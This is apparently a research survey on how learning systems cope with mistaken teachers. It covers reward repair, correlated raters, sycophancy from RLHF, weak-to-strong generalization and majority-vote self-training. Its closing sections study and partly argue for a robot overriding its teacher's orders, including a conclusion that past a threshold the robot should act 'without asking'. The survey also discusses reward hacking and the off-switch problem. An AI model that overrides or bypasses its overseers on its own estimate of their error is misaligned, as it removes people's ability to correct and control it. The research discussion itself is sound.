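In recordings of 12 people correcting a robot arm, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature they were correcting. Another 12 people then corrected a robot during four household tasks. When the robot didn't know about the relevant feature, the cautious method came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). When it did know, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method. The researchers had shown participants the desired movement beforehand, so the experiment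 tested gaps in the robot's knowledge, not theirs.

A similar check would detect some mistaken teachers in the corridor. If the learner considers only two goals, one at each end, the labels from the mirror teacher and the door teacher fit neither goal, because those labels change direction between positions 4 and 5.

However, considering more hypotheses can remove the warning. If the learner also considers that both ends might have prizes, the door teacher's labels fit perfectly when the left prize is worth 2 points more than the right. The learner would then mistake a false belief about a door for a preference between prizes. The teacher with the wrong goal triggers no warning with either set of hypotheses, because its labels are exactly what an efficient guide to position 0 would give. Even when the check works, it only makes the learner learn less. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that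 a robot should ideally also identify what is missing.

### Asking about whole outcomes

People who cannot write down a goal correctly may still recognise a bad result. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to correct a faulty reward. In one test, a grid-world reward penalised steps forward but not turns, so the learner turned on the spot and never reached the goal. The method, ITERS, shows the user what the learner does, lets them mark the unwanted part, and asks for a reason, such as "four turns in a row". It then generates similar examples with this feature and trains a network to penalise them. ITERS corrected faulty rewards in three environments, but the feedback came from a program instead of a person.

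Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for comparisons instead. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), begins with a reward function that a person has written and learns a correction to add to it:

1. The learner trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It records attempts by this policy and by a separate reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older system.
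3. The person sees pairs of attempts, one from each policy, and chooses the better one in each pair.
4. The learner fits a correction to all the answers so far, adds it to the original reward, and returns to step 1.

Many different corrections would explain the same answers, so PBRR adds two penalties when fitting a correction. Where the original reward ranked the two attempts as the person did, PBRR penalises changes to the total reward of either attempt. Where the original reward ranked them wrongly, it penalises changes to the total reward of the attempt the person preferred, so the correction mainly lowers the total reward of the other. This suits rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, as in most known examples of learners exploiting flawed rewards. Both penalties shrink over time in case the original reward was wrong in some other way.

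In the corridor, the dock teacher would write a reward that gives the left walk 18 points and the right walk −5. Suppose the teacher then watches both walks to the end and sees the left robot stop at a bin and the right robot start charging. The teacher prefers the right walk. To match that preference, the correction has to lower the left walk's score by more than 23 points, and the learner then goes right. One comparison can achieve this, but only if the reference policy reaches the dock. If it also goes left, the teacher never sees the right walk. Even a policy that takes random steps would sometimes reach the dock.

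Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks with flawed rewards:

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block the slip road |
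| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered if they only look watered | The learner never waters them all |

The experiments compared PBRR with methods that learn a reward from scratch and with other methods that repair an existing one. After two rounds of corrections, PBRR performed much better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best one on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat all of them on every task, although each result was an average of only three runs. It also learned policies that were better than the reference policies, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. Without the two penalties, performance was lower and less stable. On the insulin task, however, training for much longer on the repaired reward made performance worse.

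Once the learned policy stops changing, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy, assuming the person's answers contain no errors.

In all four tests, a program used the true reward, with some random error, to choose between attempts. The results therefore show that PBRR can repair a reward if people judge outcomes correctly, but not how often someone who has written the wrong reward can judge them correctly.

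### Asking about what the teacher may have neglected

Sometimes a more specific question can help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person does not care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

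Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It first simulates demonstrators who do or do not attend to each feature, to estimate how much variation to expect in each case. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task. ASQ then picks the set of features that the person most likely neglected and tells them what it is, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It asks for new demonstrations and uses them mainly to learn about those features, relying on the original demonstrations for the rest.

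In simulation, the robot had ten initial demonstrations and could ask for up to five more. ASQ learned a better reward than methods that asked about random features, and came close to a version that knew which features the person had neglected.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. Before giving new demonstrations, participants heard an explanation of which feature the robot was uncertain about, watched the robot perform the task, or received no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards, the quality of the robot's behaviour rose by 0.021 after the explanation, but fell by 0.016 after participants watched the robot and by 0.018 without guidance. The explanation did significantly better than either alternative.

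Most of this advantage came from knowing which demonstrations to rely on. When the robot gave all the demonstrations equal weight, its behaviour also got worse in the explanation condition, by 0.017. When it applied ASQ's weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Explanations still changed what people attended to. Most participants who had heard an explanation said they had concentrated on the named feature, while those who had watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

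The experimenters told participants all four objectives and reminded them before each condition, and the explanation always named the right feature. The study therefore shows that a question can redirect attention, which is easier than correcting a belief. ASQ would not question the corridor teacher, who goes left every time, because it treats such consistency as a sign of careful attention.

Varying the surroundings could change this. Suppose the teacher demonstrates in several corridors, always going left, with the dock on the left in some and on the right in others. The robot now reaches the dock in only some of the demonstrations, so ASQ might query the teacher about how to treat the dock. The teacher could then say that reaching the dock was the goal.

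### Showing the teacher what the learner expects

A learner can also show the teacher what it has learned so far while the teacher is teaching. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a person teaches a robot to sort objects into bins. Each time the person picks up an object, the robot looks towards the bin it predicts the object will go in. It can move more slowly to show that it is less certain.

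With simulated teachers, this feedback made teaching more effective only when the learner's initial expectations differed from those the teacher assumed. When the learner could not represent the sorting rule at all, feedback let teachers see that the learner was failing and stop teaching, whereas teachers without feedback greatly overestimated how much it had learned.

The researchers then tested the idea online with 87 people and in person with a real robot. They found that feedback could improve people's estimates of what the learner understood, change how they taught, and make the learner more accurate. The robot's gaze worked better when people knew what it meant, because some who didn't know took it as a simple acknowledgement.

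This result seems to conflict with that of Merker and colleagues, who found that watching the robot did not lead to better demonstrations. The results may differ because some errors are easier to spot than others. A glance at the wrong bin reveals one specific mistake, while a whole arm movement combines the cup's angle, its height and its distance from two other things.

In the sorting task, participants could see where each object belonged. This kind of feedback would help a teacher with the wrong goal less, because it shows where the learner differs from the teacher but not whether the teacher's goal is right. Once the corridor learner expects to go left at every position, its predictions match what the teacher wants, and the teacher may conclude that training is complete.

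### Questions that a misconception does not spoil

All these methods are open to the objection that a teacher with a settled misconception will repeat it however the learner asks. Whether the teacher does so depends on what they are wrong about. The table compares three teachers who all send the learner to position 0. The first is wrong about where the dock is but would recognise a dock on sight. The second sees the bin and mistakes it for a dock. The third is passing on an instruction to "send the robot to position 0", which someone else wrote by mistake.

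| Question | Wrong about the location | Takes the bin for a dock | Has the wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was that step good? | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading |
| Can you show me the way? | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading |
| Which of these two walks ended better? | Helpful if the ends are visible | Misleading unless the battery level is also visible | Misleading |
| What should I find at the goal? | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful only if the teacher knows the purpose |

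The objection holds for questions about steps and demonstrations, because the teacher has to use the false belief to answer them. It also holds for comparisons between short stretches of movement that end before the robot arrives anywhere. Comparisons of complete outcomes can avoid the problem, but only if the teacher can see what matters. The evaluators of the robot hand judged an outcome and still got it wrong because the video did not show whether the hand was holding the ball, and another camera angle might have helped them more than further questions.

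Asking the teacher what the learner should find at the goal works with more of these teachers, but the learner has to ask before it has any reason to be suspicious. A designer could build in one such question from the start, and also have the learner compare attempts, including one the teacher did not guide.

Some indirect evidence suggests that seeing results makes people reconsider. In the sorting experiment by Scherf and colleagues, people who believed that colour decided the right box hesitated over that choice only when they had seen how earlier episodes ended. But none of the studies of alternative questions gave people a false belief about the goal and then measured which questions could still reveal the true goal.

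The teacher with the wrong instruction is the hardest case. If this teacher does not know what the trip is for, every honest answer leads the learner back to position 0, so the learner would have to ask whoever wrote the instruction.

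## When many supervisors share the mistake

A teacher who is only passing on a wrong instruction can't correct it, so the learner might ask more teachers. This helps only if the teachers formed their beliefs separately. If nine corridor teachers each have a 70 per cent chance of knowing the correct goal, the majority points to the correct end about 90 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time when they all read the same instructions.

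Actual panels can fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the errors of nine language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. A standard formula converts k votes with an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

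k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one unanimous mistake. Just over half of the errors on those 51 questions were answers of "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5 per cent of all questions.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 audit framework, points out that people who rate under the same conditions may develop the same bias, and that quality control based on agreement among raters will not remove it. If eight of ten raters share a misconception, a rule that drops the raters who disagree most with the others will drop the two who are right.

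### Combining votes

The simplest way to combine ratings is to average them, but one extreme rater can then outweigh everyone else. If nine raters give a square −0.1 points and the tenth gives it 1,000, the mean is 99.9. The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is still −0.1. A minority cannot push the median outside the range of the majority's ratings.

That protection disappears when the majority is wrong. If eight of the ten raters give the square +10 and two give it the correct value of −0.1, the mean is 7.98 and the median is 10, so the median is further from the truth than the mean.

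The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing any of the right answers:

1. It takes the majority's answer to each question as provisionally true.
2. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
3. It works out the most probable answer to each question again, giving reliable raters more influence.
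4. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

This works well if most raters are usually right and their errors are independent. Suppose ten teachers label moves in the corridor, and eight of them think the goal is position 0. The provisional answers are then that left is good and right is bad, so the method estimates that the eight are always right and the other two always wrong. It therefore counts the two correct teachers' criticism of a step left as further evidence for going left. The labels would fit equally well if the eight were always wrong and the two always right, but a procedure that starts from the majority does not reach that explanation.

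Ghasemi and Crowley tested consensus methods on a repeated choice between ten options, with ten raters and no true rewards. Dawid-Skene performed best when 20 per cent of the raters were biased. At 40 per cent, consensus methods began to choose worse options more often, even though most raters were still truthful. At 60 per cent they failed, and their losses grew steadily with time, as happens with any learner that maximises a misleading signal. At 80 per cent, Dawid-Skene did no better than simple averaging.

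Analyzing the disagreements in a more sophisticated way would not help, because disagreement shows only how raters differ from each other. If two gauges read 9 and 11, they differ by 2 whether the true value is 10 or 20. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) make the same argument about supervisors in general, noting that adding any amount to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged.

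One of their examples resembles the two corridors with swapped prizes. Two supervisors give identical labels in two different worlds, but a student learns best by weighting them 5/8 and 3/8 in one world, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

### Checking raters against facts

Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), Ghasemi and Crowley's method of checking raters against verifiable facts, works as follows:

1. The learner gives every rater the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
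2. After each move, every rater reports a reward.
3. On a small share of moves, 10 per cent in the main experiments, the learner looks up a fact z that it can verify. It measures how far each rater's report y is from that fact.
4. It multiplies each rater's weight by e^(−η|y − z|), where η sets the size of the penalty, and rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1.
5. It learns from the weighted average of the reports.

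The learner uses the checks only to adjust its trust in the raters, so the checks do not have to describe the whole task. The guarantee for ESA assumes that biased raters do worse on the checks than truthful ones. If their average error is larger by at least γ, then after t checks the combined weight of the biased raters is at most

(number of biased raters / number of truthful raters) × e^(−ηγt)

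In the main test, the learner moves through a 10-by-10 grid. The true reward is +20 for reaching the goal, −50 for entering any of the four lava squares in the middle, and −0.1 for an ordinary move. A "candy" square also has a true reward of −0.1. Eighty per cent of the raters report the candy as +10 and the lava as −1. The check applies only to lava, where it gives the true value of −50.

Learners that used the mean or median rating settled on the candy. After a short period of checking, the ESA learner ignored the biased raters and learned to behave safely.

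The learner changes whom it trusts extremely fast. A rater who reports −1 for lava is off by 49 points, so with η at 0.5, a single check multiplies that rater's weight by e^(−24.5), or about 1 in 44 billion. The majority's share of the weight falls from 80 per cent to less than one ten-billionth. But the learner has to step into lava to get this evidence. If it checks one move in ten, it will step into lava about ten times on average before its first useful check, losing 500 points of true reward.

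### Wrong about the candy alone

Raters who were wrong only about the candy would pass the lava check. The table shows what happens to ten raters, eight of whom overrate the candy, under three assumptions about their feedback on lava.

| Reports about lava (true value −50) | Majority's weight after one check | Majority's weight after ten checks | Candy's weighted reward after ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
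| Majority says −1, minority says −50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | −0.1 |
| Everyone says −50 | 80% | 80% | 7.98 |
| Majority says −50, minority says −52 | 92% | over 99.99% | 10.0 |

If every rater is right about lava, all their errors are zero and the weights never change. The margin γ is also zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of 8/2 = 4 on the biased raters' weight, which is uninformative because no weight can exceed 1.

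In the last row, ESA makes matters worse. The two raters who are right about the candy are slightly too harsh about lava, so each check shifts trust from them to the raters with the false belief. Ghasemi and Crowley's assumption excludes both cases, but a learner without access to the true rewards cannot confirm that the assumption holds.

The reward of 7.98 for the candy creates a positive circuit of the kind that Knox and Stone describe, even though it is smaller than the reward of 20 for the goal. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, stepping on and off the candy forever is worth about 396 points, compared with at most 20 for reaching the goal once.

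### What the other tests show

Ghasemi and Crowley also tested ESA on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns true reward for staying upright and moving forward. Eight of the ten raters penalised movement in either direction. A learner that averaged the ratings learned to stand still, but an ESA learner hopped forward about as well as one trained on the true reward.

This result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the check in two ways. In one place it is a test of whether the robot makes progress when it exerts itself, but in the list of settings it is the true reward itself. If the list is right, the learner had the correct task reward on about one step in ten and could have learned from it directly. None of the paper's baselines does this, so it is unclear how much the raters contributed.

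A theorem in the paper covers raters who adapt their lies to keep their influence. If the check is an unbiased measurement of the true reward with an average error of σ, a rater whose bias exceeds 2σ will lose weight relative to truthful raters. Simulated adversaries reduced their bias almost to zero when their influence depended on it. But the lava check does not measure the true reward everywhere, so the theorem does not limit what raters can say about the candy. Even where the theorem applies, a bias of 2σ can change the learner's choice between two options that are nearly equal in value.

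ESA also fails when all the raters are biased. Ghasemi and Crowley say that all the weights then fall to zero and the learner behaves at random instead of following the raters. But their published algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1 after every check, so they cannot all reach zero. If the raters make equal errors, each keeps its original weight. If one errs slightly less than the others, it eventually gains almost all the weight, even though it is also wrong. The safe fallback would need another rule that stops the learner from using the feedback when every rater does badly on the checks.

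### How many correct labels are enough

Correct labels take a lot of effort to obtain, so it matters how many a learner needs. Li and Cai calculate how many are needed to choose the weight given to each of several supervisors, when the student is a linear learner and performance is measured by squared error. The number needed depends on how many independent ways the supervisors' lessons differ, which is at most one less than the number of supervisors. It does not depend on the student's size or complexity.

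For example, ten supervisors can differ in at most nine independent ways. If the average square of a correct label is at most 1 in every situation, 900 correct labels are enough to reduce the expected loss from choosing the wrong weights to 0.01 or less. This loss is measured against the best possible weighting of those ten supervisors, which may still contain a mistake they all make.

The labels also have to cover the situations that the supervisors get wrong. If the supervisors are wrong about a situation that occurs once in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 900 correct labels has a 41 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

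An average error rate can also hide mistakes concentrated in one kind of task. Sumyk and Kosovan correct their vision-language judge's verdicts using the same error rates for every task on a given operating system. If the judge completely misunderstood one kind of task and hardly misunderstood the others, the correction would be right on average but would still favour the wrong outcome on that kind of task.

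### Raters who share the user's false belief

Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to maximise the predicted reward. A belief that many raters share can therefore become part of the reward.

Sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user who is wrong, may partly arise this way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider two reasons why raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief. Raters may know the answer is wrong but find it kinder or more supportive, or they may hold the false belief themselves. Only raters who hold the false belief are mistaken teachers in the sense of the corridor example.

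A mistaken belief shared by many raters could combine with a reluctance to contradict the user. Suppose that raters who share the belief choose the answer that agrees with the user 90 per cent of the time, and that the others choose the correction 90 per cent of the time. The reward model will favour agreement if more than half of the raters share the belief. If the others choose the correction only 70 per cent of the time, because some of them dislike contradicting the user, that threshold falls to one third.

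Training can then amplify a modest preference. In the idealised form of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training. Suppose a model originally agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing answers earn 1 point more than corrections. Agreement rises to 54 per cent at β = 1 and 76 per cent at β = 2. If the original model almost never agrees with the belief, agreement stays low after moderate training.

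To test how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake received a higher average reward. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, drawing more samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

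These results show that some reward models favour false beliefs, but the experiment did not measure what the original raters believed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if raters' own misconceptions are an important cause of sycophancy, models should become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. They do not test this.

They also derive the smallest change that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would cancel the advantage of agreement and keep the rate at 30 per cent. To apply the penalty, the designer needs a program that recognises agreement and must know which of the users' beliefs are false.

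### When the student knows better

A language model may already have the knowledge that its supervisors lack. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied whether training on a weaker supervisor's labels could bring out this knowledge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers:

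performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, a student trained by that supervisor scores 75 and a student trained on correct answers scores 90, the supervisor's student has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 90. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60, so it would recover none of the gap.

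On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with almost no recovery for the weakest supervisors. Students that learned to predict human preferences between chatbot answers usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to learning a goal from feedback, because the resulting reward model determines what a chatbot is later trained to achieve.

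Burns and colleagues then added a confidence term to the training objective, which strengthens the student's confidence in its own answer even when the supervisor's label disagrees. If the student is fairly confident that an answer is wrong but the supervisor labels it right, ordinary training pushes the student towards "right" and the new term pushes back. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It helped less, or did harm, when the student was not much stronger than the supervisor.

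The confidence term works only if the student's reason for confidence did not come from the supervisor. GPT-4 had learned from a vast amount of text before it saw any weak labels. The corridor learner starts with no knowledge of either end, so if its teacher leads it left from the beginning, greater confidence in its own estimates would only reinforce the teacher's mistake.

Training for longer on weak labels can also undo the benefit. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered an additional 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct answers.

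### Which errors the student inherits

In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Part of the reason may be that a small model's errors are hard for another model to predict. Burns and colleagues warn that a student could learn to imitate systematic errors that are easy to learn. In their initial experiments with different kinds of error, the student improved more on its supervisor when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. They add that future models will probably understand human behavior well, which could make human errors easier to imitate than those of a small language model.

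Later theory makes this distinction more precise. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compares what the student and its supervisor can represent internally. The more the correct labels depend on patterns that the student could learn but its supervisor could not, the further the student falls short. In Li and Cai's model, the student filters out errors that it cannot represent and inherits the rest in full.

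The supervisor with the fewest errors is not always the best teacher. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 10, of which 9 comes from patterns the student cannot represent. Another has a squared error of 4, all of it in patterns the student can learn. The student inherits an error of 1 from the first supervisor and 4 from the second. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. They tested only artificial data and linear students, so the size of this effect in large language models is unknown.

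A false belief about a goal is likely to produce the kind of errors a student inherits. "Left is always good" is about the simplest rule the corridor learner could represent. More labels do not remove such an error either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, a 2025 theoretical paper, shows that in its framework a student trained on biased labels does not converge to the correct answer even with unlimited data. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical.

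Another theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) limit the student's performance. A supervisor with a settled misconception does poorly on both, since it is confident in the cases where it is wrong.

### Learning from one's own majority

A language model can also supervise itself by majority vote. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, the model answers the same question many times, and answers that match the most common one earn a reward. This requires no answer key, but the votes all come from one model, so they tend to reflect the same misconceptions.

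*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 answers to a mathematics question. Eighteen are the same wrong answer, ten are correct, and four are other wrong answers. The 18 each receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward, 18/32, from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. The most common wrong answer gets a training signal of about +0.9, while the correct answer gets about −1.1. After the update, the model is more likely to give that wrong answer again, which can make the majority larger next time.

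The usual measure of reward accuracy can miss this. Suppose all 32 answers to another question are wrong, but only six agree. The reward is wrong for those six and correctly zero for the other 26, so it is 81 per cent accurate even though every answer it reinforces is wrong. Shen and colleagues examined training on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and found that reward accuracy was 94.67 per cent at the start and 94.21 per cent at the end. In the final stage, 82 per cent of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

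Several recent methods try to correct the majority by rewording the question, asking the model to reflect on its answers, or training a checker on answers that most samples agree on. Shen and colleagues object that these signals may contain the same errors as the original votes. Their own method, TRUER, brings in outside information from a small set of questions with known answers:

1. The researchers collect a model's solutions to these questions and train a second model, the rectifier, to score each solution from 0 to 9. Training gives extra weight to wrong answers that were popular and correct answers that were not.
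2. They then stop training the rectifier and use it on new questions whose answers it has not seen.
3. For each new question, the rectifier checks a solution that gives the most common answer. If the score is at least 5, that answer earns the reward.
4. If the rectifier rejects the answer, it checks the second most common one.
5. If it does not accept that one either, no answer earns a reward.

In the example with 32 answers, a rectifier that judged both answers accurately would reject the majority and reward the ten correct answers instead. If it only rejected the majority, the model would not reinforce the mistake, but it would have nothing better to learn.

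TRUER produced more accurate rewards and better final performance than ordinary TTRL in all nine combinations of models and tests. The researchers repeated only one combination with different random seeds, a small Qwen3 model trained on 40 competition problems. Averaged over three runs, 55.4 per cent of the model's single attempts were correct after TTRL, 60.0 per cent after TRUER and 64.7 per cent after training with the true answers.

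The quality of the rectifier matters. On one set of responses, an untrained rectifier accepted 52 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 18 per cent after training. On another test, the model did slightly worse with an untrained rectifier (19.0 per cent correct) than with none (20.2 per cent). Even a trained rectifier sometimes makes the model reinforce a mistake, and the method cannot reward a correct answer that is only the third most common.

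All the tests used mathematics problems, where someone can establish the correct answer in advance. For MATH500, the researchers set aside 130 questions with known answers to develop the rectifier. The people who supply the answers for such a set must not share the model's misconception, or the rectifier will learn to reject correct answers that are in the minority.

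## Deciding when to act against the teacher

A learner that can dismiss mistaken feedback can also dismiss correct feedback. REPaIR, for example, sometimes reverses a good teacher's labels. Before overriding its teacher, a learner has to weigh the chance that the teacher is wrong against what it would lose if the teacher is right.

### How strong the evidence must be

In the two corridors compared earlier, walking right gains 12 points if the teacher is wrong (15 instead of 3) and loses 18 if the teacher is right (0 instead of 18). If p is the probability of a misconception, going right pays on average only if

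12p > 18(1 − p), which gives p > 0.6

Suppose the learner starts from the 5 per cent chance of a misconception used earlier, which is odds of 1 to 19. A probability of 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1. Evidence multiplies the odds by the number of times likelier it is under a misconception than without one, so to reach the threshold it must be at least

1.5 × 19 = 28.5

times likelier. A second teacher who is also wrong 5 per cent of the time, and who independently points right, supplies a factor of only 19, so the learner should still go left. If a third independent teacher points right as well, the odds of a misconception rise to 19 to 1 and the learner should go right.

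Because misconceptions are rare, even an accurate alarm can do harm. Suppose an alarm detects 95 per cent of mistaken teachers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct ones. Among 1,000 teachers, 50 are mistaken, and the alarm flags on average 47.5 of them along with 47.5 of the other 950. Overriding everyone it flags gains 570 points per episode from the mistaken teachers and loses 855 from the correct ones. Overriding would break even if the false-alarm rate fell to 3.3 per cent.

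The threshold also depends on the stakes. If walking right when the teacher was correct wrecked the robot and lost 1,000 points, the learner would need to be 98.8 per cent sure that the teacher had a misconception before walking right. Its evidence would have to be about 1,583 times more likely if the teacher had a misconception than if the teacher was correct.

### Resisting bad corrections and good ones

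Making a learner less responsive to correction does not help if it then ignores good corrections as well as bad ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found this pattern in language models. Each model received suggested answers attributed either to the user or to an outside source described as reliable. Some suggestions were wrong, while others would have corrected the model's own mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent, so Opus 5 looked much harder to mislead. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27 per cent of the outside source's suggestions, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Techniques that reduced a model's agreement with the user also reduced its acceptance of the source's suggestions, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

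Part of this link may come from cutting the models' reasoning short. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones went together when models could not finish reasoning. With more room to reason, the two separated, and self-correction became the larger effect in most settings. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the challenge contained no new information. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models were also somewhat selective. They gave way more often when their original answer was wrong, and reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones. However, a claim of authority made models give way more often whether their original answer was right or wrong, which would benefit a confident teacher with the wrong goal.

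### What a robot gains by disobeying

The formal case for overriding comes from Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They point out that people sometimes give orders that do not serve their own preferences, and a robot that always obeys can never do better than its orders. In their model, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same reward,

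R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

where φ lists the features of an action and θ gives the weight of each. Only the person knows θ. The person usually orders good actions but sometimes errs, and costly errors are less likely than cheap ones. The robot infers θ from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under its estimate.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the average of θ, given those orders, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it picks the action with the highest expected reward and obeying is one of its options. Always obeying is best only if the person never errs. The careless corridor teacher, for example, slips one time in ten. A learner that pools this teacher's labels soon works out that the goal is position 7, and from then on it saves 2 points each time it ignores a slip between positions 2 and 6.

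In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot used a simpler estimate, the θ that made the past orders most probable. It earned more reward than an obedient robot, and it obeyed less and less until it followed only the best orders. With more error-prone people, the eventual gain was larger but took longer to appear, because their orders were weaker evidence. The simpler estimate also has a safety advantage, because a robot using it follows the first order it receives if any θ could justify that order, and it acts the same way whatever error rate its designer assumes.

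These results assume the person knows θ, so they do not cover a teacher who has the wrong goal. The corridor teacher's orders are perfectly consistent with a prize at position 0, so a robot that infers θ from them will go left.

The results also change when the robot's model omits something the person cares about. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, which score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. No weights make the middle action the single best, so the robot will never follow an order to take it. The person may have a good reason for the order, such as a third feature missing from the robot's model. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could earn less than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the true model but still earned more than a robot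 that always obeyed, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few. Nobody has a general solution for missing features, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists recognising them as an open challenge.

Other researchers justify overriding the teacher by what the machine can see. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) starts from a guide dog that refuses to step into a road because it has noticed a danger its handler cannot see. A corridor learner that has visited both ends is in a similar position. According to *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a machine should first work out the person's plan, then check it against both the immediate aim and the machine's own standing goals. The corridor teacher's plan serves its immediate aim perfectly, so the check would reveal a conflict only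 if the learner also had a standing goal that position 0 does not serve, such as keeping its battery charged.

### Why a robot might let a person stop it

People who favour deference worry about machines that nobody can correct. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) argues that a language model should push back on harmful instructions, but that people may then be unable to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a design that gives the robot a reason to let people stop it.

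In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Deciding alone is worth at most the larger of 0 and the average of U. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

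We can put the corridor in the same form. The proposed action is to go right against the teacher, and going left has a value of 0. The table gives the average value of each choice if the person who answers knows where the larger prize is.

| Chance that the teacher is wrong | Obey | Override at once | Propose and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −16.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 10.8 |

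Even at 90 per cent, waiting is better than overriding, because the person can prevent the remaining mistakes. But if the corridor teacher answers "no" in both corridors, every value in the last column falls to 0. Above the threshold of 0.6, the robot would then do best to go right without asking.

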